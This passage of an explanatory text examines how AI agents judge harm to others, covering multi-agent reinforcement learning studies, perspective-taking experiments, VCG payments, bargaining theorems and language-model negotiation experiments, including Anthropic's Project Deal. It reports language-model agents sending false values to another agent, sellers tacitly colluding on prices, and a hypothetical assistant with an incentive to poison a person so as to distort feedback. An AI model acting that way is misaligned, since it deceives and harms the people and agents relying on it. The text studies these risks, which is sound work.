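Mohamed and colleagues tested this approach on a larger scale. Each agent learned a model of its own reward from its own experience. It then watched what the others did and used the model to estimate what it would have earned in their place. A running total of these estimates showed how well each of the others seemed to be doing.

The agents used these totals in a *social preference*, a part of an agent's objective that depends on how others are doing. A benevolent agent gains when the others' average outcome rises. An inequity-averse agent loses when it is either behind or ahead of the others. A third kind of agent gives fixed weights to its own outcome and the others'.

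The researchers tried two ways of using the estimates. One added the social preference to the agent's reward. The other left the reward unchanged and altered how the agent learns, so that it repeats actions more often when good outcomes for others followed them. Adding the preference to the reward worked better for inequity aversion, while changing the learning generally worked better for benevolence.

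The researchers also tested a *look-ahead* for agents that added the preference to their reward. The look-ahead estimates how much reward another agent can expect from its current position. The agent makes this estimate with the function it uses to estimate its own future reward.

They used three games:

- **Escape Room (five agents):** At least three agents must pull a lever, at a cost of 1 each, to open a door. Any agent at the door then earns 10.
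- **Clean Up (five agents):** Each apple is worth 1, but apples stop growing unless someone cleans the river, which earns nothing.
- **Commons Harvest (seven agents):** Apples grow back only if agents leave some uneaten. An agent can also pay 1 to fire a beam that costs its target 50.

In the following results, the benevolent agents with their own reward models used the modified learning, while the inequity-averse agents added the preference to their reward and used the look-ahead. *Nash welfare* is roughly the geometric mean of the agents' returns, so it drops sharply if any agent gets very little. Its scale differs in Escape Room because the researchers shifted the returns there to allow for negative values. All figures are averages over eight training runs.

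| Game | Agents | Total return | Nash welfare | Return of worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room | Self-interested | −0.3 | 4.95 | −0.25 |
| | Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0 | 6.96 | −1 |
| | Benevolent, own reward model | 15.7 | 6.78 | −1 |
| | Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0 | 6.96 | −1 |
| | Inequity-averse, own reward model | 17.0 | 6.96 | −1 |
| Clean Up | Self-interested | 248 | 37 | 5 |
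| | Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| | Benevolent, own reward model | 1,286 | 214 | 83 |
| | Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 178 | 96 |
| | Inequity-averse, own reward model | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |
| Commons Harvest | Self-interested | 211 | 30 | 28 |
| | Benevolent, true rewards | 657 | 6 | 1 |
| | Benevolent, own reward model | 416 | 36 | 9 |
| | Inequity-averse, true rewards | −1,935 | 0.2 | −771 |
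| | Inequity-averse, own reward model | 271 | 15 | 0.3 |

Agents can learn to cooperate without seeing one another's rewards. However, every agent in these games valued the same events equally, so projection caused no error. The results therefore don't show that projection is safe when agents' rewards differ.

In Commons Harvest, a high Nash welfare score is not evidence that agents care about others. The highest score in the game, 42, came from a control group whose agents ignored the others and only rescaled their own rewards.

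### Why true rewards sometimes led to worse sharing

In Clean Up, the inequity-averse agents shared better when they estimated each other's rewards than when they saw the true ones. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the true rewards were misleading, because an agent that is cleaning has earned nothing recently and so looks far behind one that has just eaten, even though apples will soon grow for it to eat. Agents that saw the true rewards stopped eating altogether when the penalty for being ahead was strong, so the researchers had to give them a weak penalty, which did less to even out the work.

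The agents with their own reward models used the look-ahead, so they credited the cleaner with the apples it could expect. Without the look-ahead, their total return was about half as high. Their advantage therefore seems to come from the look-ahead, not from their ignorance of others' rewards. A fairer comparison would also give the look-ahead to agents that know others' true rewards, but the researchers reported that combination only for agents that saw part of the map. They also say they have not tested their explanation directly.

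The same mistake could affect a harm assessment. Someone who judged the cleaner only by its reward so far would conclude that it was badly off, even if they knew that reward exactly. The assessor also needs to count the reward the cleaner can expect later.

Benevolent agents shared badly for a different reason. An extra apple adds the same amount to the group's total reward whoever eats it, so benevolence gives an agent little reason to care how the group divides the apples. When agents saw each other's true rewards, the group split into eaters and cleaners, and the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. Agents that added benevolence to their reward using their own estimates of others' rewards split in the same way, so seeing the true rewards can't fully explain the split.

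In Commons Harvest, inequity-averse agents that had access to others' true rewards could see exactly who was ahead, and in some groups they fired at one another. Their results averaged −1,935 but varied enormously between runs. The agents that used estimates had a weaker penalty for being behind, and so less reason to fire, which makes it hard to tell how much it mattered whether the rewards were true or estimated.

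In Escape Room, better information didn't get the agents to share the job of pulling the lever either. The same three pulled it every time until the researchers gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated past returns and reduced its reward when it had been ahead. In one set of runs, this raised the worst-off agent's return from −1 to 1.27 but lowered the total from 17 to 13.1. All the agents now pulled sometimes, but they had no way to agree on whose turn it was, so exactly three pulled on the first step only 18% of the time. In a smaller test with benevolent agents, replacing the private estimates with a shared record of true returns made almost no difference.

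### When agents see only part of the map

Mohamed and colleagues then limited each agent's view to a small window around itself. An agent judging another had to use the other agent's window, which might show a part of the map that the judging agent had never seen from that position.

The benevolent agents with their own reward models did well, still collecting about 1,280 apples in Clean Up. With a form of memory, they collected 1,725 and shared them more evenly than any other group. But inequity-averse agents with their own reward models collected nothing without memory and only about 400 apples with it.

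The problem was the look-ahead, not the agents' reward estimates, whose correlation with the true rewards stayed at 0.98 or above. Without the look-ahead, the agents that estimated rewards collected 111 apples. Agents that saw the true rewards collected 573 apples without it and none with it. With the look-ahead, agents misjudged what the others could expect to earn and reacted to inequalities that did not exist. The same look-ahead had helped when agents could see the whole map.

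A may know B's current reward but misjudge B's future rewards. An assessor therefore needs to check A's estimates of future rewards separately, especially when A and B see the world from different positions.

### When some agents value apples double

In a final test, two of the five agents in Clean Up valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. The other three underestimated its value to these two by half, while these two overestimated its value to the other three.

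Even so, the groups whose agents applied their own reward models to others shared more evenly than the groups that knew others' true rewards. The worst-off agent received 101 instead of 1 under benevolence, and 224 instead of 117 under inequity aversion. These results don't show that projection is harmless, because the agents that knew the true rewards did not use them, and a mistake about others' values can't do much damage if agents would ignore the correct values anyway. In every group, the two high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others and ended up with about twice the return. The researchers had also kept the settings they chose when everyone valued apples equally.

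It isn't obvious how agents should respond to the difference. Suppose the group has 1,600 apples.

| Division | Each high-value agent's return | Each other agent's return | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal apples | 640 | 320 | 2,240 |
| Equal returns | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |
| All apples to the high-value agents | 1,600 | 0 | 3,200 |

An agent that wants equal returns should leave the high-value agents fewer apples, while one that wants the highest total should leave them more. Correcting A's estimate would therefore change its behaviour in opposite directions, depending on its social preference.

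*Fairness over Equality* (2026) studied games in which agents differed in their rewards and in what their actions could do. Standard inequity aversion handled these differences poorly and sometimes gave agents a reason to stop cooperating. Cooperation improved when the researchers adjusted for how much each agent could earn, gave different kinds of agent different weights, and used only local information. With such adjustments, an agent that values apples twice as much as others do might not count as ahead just because its return is twice as high, though the designer still has to decide whether that is fair.

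Mohamed and colleagues suggest a harder test in which agents receive the true rewards and a strong penalty for being ahead, so that they would respond to the difference if they could see it. Including events that some agents like and others dislike would also help. Everyone in Clean Up likes apples, so an agent that projects misjudges the size of a loss but never mistakes a loss for a gain. The study therefore does not show how often projection would make an agent miss a harm completely. It also used only one learning algorithm, and the researchers chose each group's settings from two or three trial runs.

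### Starting from one's own reward and correcting it

Mohamed and colleagues propose that an agent could start with its own reward model and correct it by watching others. The agents of Albarracin and colleagues already do something similar. They assume that a partner reasons as they do, but infer its particular tendencies from its moves.

Suppose A initially gives an 80% probability to B losing 2, as A itself would, and 20% to B losing 10. The expected harm is 3.6, so A would take the slot. A then watches B respond when other robots try to take its slot. Under the softmax rule with β = 0.2, B defends its slot 88% of the time if the loss is 10, as before, and 60% of the time if the loss is 2. Each defence A sees therefore multiplies the odds of the larger loss by about 1.47.

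After two defences in a row, A puts the probability of the larger loss at 35%, just below the 37.5% at which it would leave the slot. After three, the probability is 44% and the expected harm is 5.5, so A leaves the slot. If A had been certain from the start that B was like itself, no number of defences would have changed its choice.

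## Asking other agents what they value

A had to see B defend its slot three times in a row before deciding to leave the slot alone. It could have asked B instead. People who want to understand someone often try to imagine that person's point of view rather than watching what the person does or asking them.

### Imagining compared with asking

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether imagining another person's perspective helps people understand that person. The researchers first described some of the tests to 336 people online. About 68% predicted that participants told to imagine the other person's perspective would do better than participants not told to.

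In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers' emotions from faces, eyes or postures, or tried to spot fake smiles and lies. In the next nine, most participants predicted what a partner or a stranger would like or think. Across all 25 experiments, imagining the other person's perspective made people slightly less accurate, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32).

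The instruction could make people rely less on their own point of view, but what they used instead was no more accurate. Relying less on oneself can even be a mistake when two people are alike. In a 1987 experiment by Hoch, married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences better if they had assumed those preferences were identical to their own.

The last experiment compared imagining being one's partner with asking the partner questions. In each of 104 couples, together for an average of 10 years, one partner predicted how much the other would agree with 20 statements, on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, as if they were the partner. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. Partners answered in words, so the predictors still had to work out the ratings.

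| What the predictor did first | Average error in points | Exactly right, out of 20 | How many they thought were exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose their own strategy | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined being their partner | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

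Asking helped only with the statements that a couple had discussed. The statements came from a survey whose items were meant to be unrelated, so an answer to one revealed little about the others. Similarly, A might learn how much B values a charging slot and still know nothing about how much a late delivery would harm B.

The predictors hardly noticed how much asking had helped. Every group greatly overestimated its accuracy, and the differences in confidence between the groups were too small to distinguish from chance.

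The experiment compared predictions with the ratings that partners gave a few minutes later, so it shows that asking people is a good way to predict what they will report, but not that their reports are correct. The partners also had no reason to lie. The conversations may have changed some opinions, since couples who discussed every statement agreed with each other more than couples who discussed none.

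### Exaggeration when reports are free

B has a reason to lie. With λ = 1, A leaves the slot alone if it believes that B would lose more than 5. If B would really lose 3 but reports 6, it keeps the slot and avoids losing 3, while A misses a gain of 5, so the two robots are 2 worse off together. A more harm-averse agent is easier to fool, since with λ = 2.5, B only has to report a loss above 2.

A may anticipate this and ignore B's report. Any robot that would lose something by giving up its slot gains by reporting a loss above 5, so A can't learn the size of the loss from the report. A then falls back on its initial estimate of the harm, 3.6, and takes the slot, even if B would lose 10 and honestly reports it.

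Language models do misreport when they have something to gain. In one demonstration from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, an agent told another the values of cells on a map, and 72 of the 128 values it reported were false. All eight runs contained false reports. When the agent misreported, it usually gave a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2, which was plausible but enough to change the other agent's choice.

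### Charging for reported harm

The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*, which takes its name from three economists, removes the gain from exaggerating. Each agent reports what every possible outcome is worth to it, and a coordinator chooses the outcome with the highest total. Each agent then pays for the reported loss that its participation causes the others. If a\* is the chosen outcome and v̂_j(a) is the value that agent j reports for outcome a, agent i pays

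p_i = max_a Σ v̂_j(a) − Σ v̂_j(a\*),

where both sums leave out i. The first term is the best total the others could have had if i had not taken part, and the second is the total they actually get.

At the dock, the slot is worth 5 to A and 10 to B. B keeps it and pays 5, the value A would have got from the slot if B had not been there. A pays nothing, because B gets the same outcome with or without A. A could win the slot only by reporting more than 10, and it would then pay 10 for a slot worth 5 to it.

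Suppose again that B would lose only 3. If both robots report honestly, A gets the slot and pays 3. If B reports 6, it keeps the slot but pays 5 for something worth 3, so it loses 2 by lying, the same amount that the two robots lose together.

Nisarg Shah gives a short proof in his lecture slides that honesty is always the best strategy. Agent i ends up with its true value for a\*, plus the values the others report for a\*, minus an amount that its own report can't affect. It therefore wants the coordinator to choose the outcome with the highest sum of its true value and the others' reported values, which the coordinator does when i reports honestly. The argument holds even if the other agents are lying.

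The payment resembles the harm measure h_j with the agent's absence as the baseline, except that one agent's gain can cancel another's loss. Suppose A's participation reduces B's value by 10 and increases C's by 4. A pays 6, although it has done 10 units of harm to B. The mechanism is designed to maximise total value, so it allows any harm that comes with a larger gain.

It also takes no account of who had a claim to the slot. B had booked it and still has to pay 5 to keep it. Someone who thinks the booking gave B a right to the slot will find this charge hard to justify.

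### Money, budgets and collusion

In *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham explain that a VCG mechanism makes honesty the best strategy and chooses an efficient outcome whenever money simply adds to or subtracts from every agent's other rewards. Further assumptions are needed to guarantee that the coordinator doesn't have to put in money and that every agent is willing to take part.

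The robots therefore need something they can transfer, such as credits for computing time, and a credit has to be worth the same to both. If B's owner is short of credits, each one is worth more to B, so B will offer fewer of them to avoid the same loss. The coordinator may then give the slot to A even though losing it would hurt B more. Credits put the robots' reports on a common scale, but that scale measures willingness to pay rather than harm.

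Giving B's payment of 5 to A, as compensation for going without the slot, would give A a reason to exaggerate. A could report that the slot was worth 9, knowing that B would still win and would have to pay 9. To keep A honest, the coordinator must not let A's share depend on A's report. The usual solution is for the coordinator to keep the money, which leaves the two robots 5 poorer as a pair.

Honesty is the best strategy for an agent acting alone, but agents that work together can gain by lying. Suppose robots C and D would each gain 1 if the dock closed for cleaning, and B would lose 10. If C alone reports a gain of 20, the dock closes, but C pays 9 to gain 1. If C and D both report 20, neither pays anything, because either report would have closed the dock without the other. C and D then gain 1 each, and B loses 10.

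Agents may learn to cooperate in this way without being told to. In another experiment from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, three language-model sellers competed for ten rounds and could send one another messages. The cheapest seller won each sale, and the prompts didn't mention coordination, but prices still rose steadily or stayed high in 4 of 15 runs. Three of those four runs used prompts that gave the sellers a patient, long-term personality.

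### When A has to buy the slot

If the booking gives B a right to the slot, A should have to buy it. Suppose A would gain 5 from the slot and B would lose 2 by giving it up, so A should get it. To make honesty the best strategy for both, the coordinator can charge A the loss that B reports and pay B the gain that A reports. A then pays 2 and B receives 5, so someone else has to supply the remaining 3.

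Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that changing the rules can't solve this problem in general. In their model, a buyer and a seller each know what an item is worth to them. Each regards the other's value as a random draw from a continuous range, independent of their own, and the two ranges overlap. Both are neutral towards risk. Under these conditions, no set of rules can achieve all of the following:

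- The item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the trade has to put in money.

The result covers haggling as well as formal mechanisms. In any strategic bargaining game, a coordinator could ask the two sides for their true values and then make the moves that each would have made, including any bluffs. Neither side would then have a reason to lie to the coordinator. Any limit on what honest reporting can achieve therefore applies to bargaining too.

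If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, perfectly efficient trade needs an average subsidy of at least 16.7. That equals the average gain from such trade, so the subsidy would use up the entire benefit. Without a subsidy, no rule produces a larger average gain than having unbiased traders name their prices and trade at the midpoint, as in the earlier example. Only 56% of worthwhile trades then happen, but they tend to be the more valuable ones, so the traders get 84% of the possible gain.

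The theorem does not apply if only a few values are possible. Suppose A would gain 5, and everyone knows that B would lose either 2 or 10. At a fixed price of 4, B sells if it would lose 2 and refuses if it would lose 10, which is right in both cases. But if a loss of 4.5 were also possible, B would refuse the price in that case, even though A would gain more than B would lose.

Other exceptions depend on how people value money. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption that a person's wealth has no effect on what the item is worth to them. They show that efficient trade is then possible if private information doesn't affect the traders' utilities too strongly. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* also lists several earlier proofs that markets approach full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, so a warehouse with hundreds of robots and slots may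 lose much less to private information than A and B do.

### When an honest report is wrong

A payment can give B a reason to report what it believes, but that belief may be wrong. If B believes it would lose 3 when it would really lose 10, A gets the slot for a payment of 3, and B stops in the middle of its shift.

People can also fail to notice a loss after it has happened. In *Project Deal*, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026, AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and negotiated in a chat channel without consulting the employee.

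Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Employees with the weaker model got worse deals. For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more than Haiku sellers on average, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences were substantial given the median price of $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

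The employees then rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those by Haiku agents 4.06. Employees also ranked the results of all four markets without knowing which models had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

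This is only moderate evidence that people didn't notice. With 28 people, the true share who would prefer their Opus results could be from about 40% to 80%. The markets also gave people different items, so someone could reasonably prefer a bundle that contained worse bargains. If the ends of the fairness scale stood for the buyer and the seller, bad deals in the two roles could have cancelled out in the average. Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot, and the participants were volunteers from its staff.

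An assessor who only asked people whether their deals were fair would have found no difference between the models. Anthropic found the difference by comparing prices for the same item. Whether an unnoticed loss counts as harm depends on whether reward means satisfied preferences or experience. If it means satisfied preferences, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that nobody lost anything.

The wording of a question can also lead to a wrong estimate. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had judged his taste well but overlooked that a second snowboard is worth much less than the first. Similarly, if A asks B whether charging matters to it, B's answer may be honest but not help A decide. A better question is how much work B would lose if it missed this slot with its battery at its current level.

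A third party can also interfere with the answer. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* describes a hypothetical scenario in which two people have different preferences about vaccines. Each has an AI assistant that uses its owner's feedback to learn what to make. One assistant has a reason to poison the other assistant's owner, so that she gives no feedback and her assistant never learns what she wants.

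The post also proves that if a manipulator could have produced any behaviour and doesn't care which, the victim's behaviour reveals nothing about the victim's rewards. An observer who can't tell whether the victim was manipulated has the same problem.

The proposed remedy is to have each assistant assume that all people value similar things. Other people's feedback then helps it learn what its own owner wants, so it has a reason not to interfere with that feedback. But this deliberately makes the assistant project some people's values onto others. The post acknowledges that the assumption may be false, and that the assistant's reason not to interfere weakens as it becomes surer of its owner's preferences.

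### What the other side does with the answer

An accurate answer reduces harm only if the agent that receives it uses it well. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, from May 2026, tested this with language models negotiating the sale of a car. The models had to agree on ten terms, including the price, model, warranty and delivery date. The researchers gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations in each case. They also explicitly told the informed agents to use the list to their own advantage.

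The following scores run from 0, where an agent would walk away, to 1, the agent's ideal deal. They are averages over deals completed by Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

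When only the seller was informed, the buyer did better and the seller did slightly worse. Informed sellers gave buyers more of what they wanted but didn't reliably ask for anything in return. The buyer's gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the seller's loss could be. Information still made the deals less wasteful. When both sides had it, their average distance from the nearest efficient deal fell from 0.084 to about 0.05.

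The averages leave out failed negotiations. If each failure counts as 0 for both sides, informing only the seller lowers the combined score from 0.95 to 0.87. The extra failures may be due to chance, and they did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with another 2025 model, DeepSeek-R1. In that test, informing the seller again helped the buyer but not the seller.

The researchers also had the agents state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. This did not make deals more efficient, and when both Qwen agents were informed, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. The agents could describe a sensible exchange, but their proposals often conflicted from one turn to the next.

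Other information is easier to exploit. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, published in March 2026, reports a bargaining experiment in which a supplier and a purchaser had ten rounds to agree on a price. In one setting, the product cost the supplier 40 and the purchaser would pay up to 120. In the other, the figures were 70 and 150. Either way, a deal created 80 units of value to divide. The supplier had one of four levels of information about the purchaser: none; a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry; certainty that the purchase was urgent and that there was no other supplier; or that same certainty plus the purchaser's maximum price.

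Suppliers took their largest shares when they knew the maximum, at 56% of the value in the first setting and 68% in the second. The 68% share corresponds to a price of about 124, compared with 110 under an even split, so the purchaser was about 14 worse off.

Partial information could be worse for both sides. When suppliers in the second setting knew about the urgency but not the maximum price, almost no negotiations succeeded, and each failure lost the whole 80. But the researchers ran each version only three times, and the effects were irregular. A vague hint slightly reduced the supplier's share in one setting and increased it in the other. The experiment shows that disclosure can hurt the agent whose position is revealed, but not how often.

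The two studies may differ because of the kind of information involved. Knowing an agent's priorities can help the other side find exchanges that benefit both, but knowing its maximum price mainly shows how far it can be pushed. An agent that would answer honestly may therefore have good reason not to answer.

### When to ask, observe or charge

Asking works best when the other agent knows what it would lose and gains nothing by lying. This is true of two robots that have the same owner and are both built to maximise the total work they do. An honest answer also fixes the scale of B's rewards, which behaviour leaves undetermined, so A can then estimate B's other losses from its behaviour without asking each time. Answers are most useful when a decision is close, so A has little reason to ask about every small conflict.

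When B has a reason to exaggerate, A should look for choices that require B to give something up. A robot that would really lose 10 should be willing to do 8 units of extra work to keep its slot, and one that would lose 3 should not. This test needs no payment between the robots, but it works only if B expects to have to do the work. B's defence of its slot is less reliable evidence once B knows that A is drawing conclusions from it, because B can defend the slot more often to make its loss look larger. The more B has to give up to defend the slot, the less it gains from exaggerating in this way.

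Charging makes most sense when robots with different owners compete for slots every day, have a currency worth about the same to each of them, and can't easily collude. It makes less sense when the agent that would be hurt can't pay, or when no payment could make up for the loss. The warehouse first has to decide whether a booking gives a robot a right to its slot, because that determines who pays.

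Whichever method the warehouse uses, B can report its loss to a coordinator instead of to A. The coordinator then tells A only whether it may take the slot, so A learns whether B's loss is above or below the threshold, but not how large the loss is.
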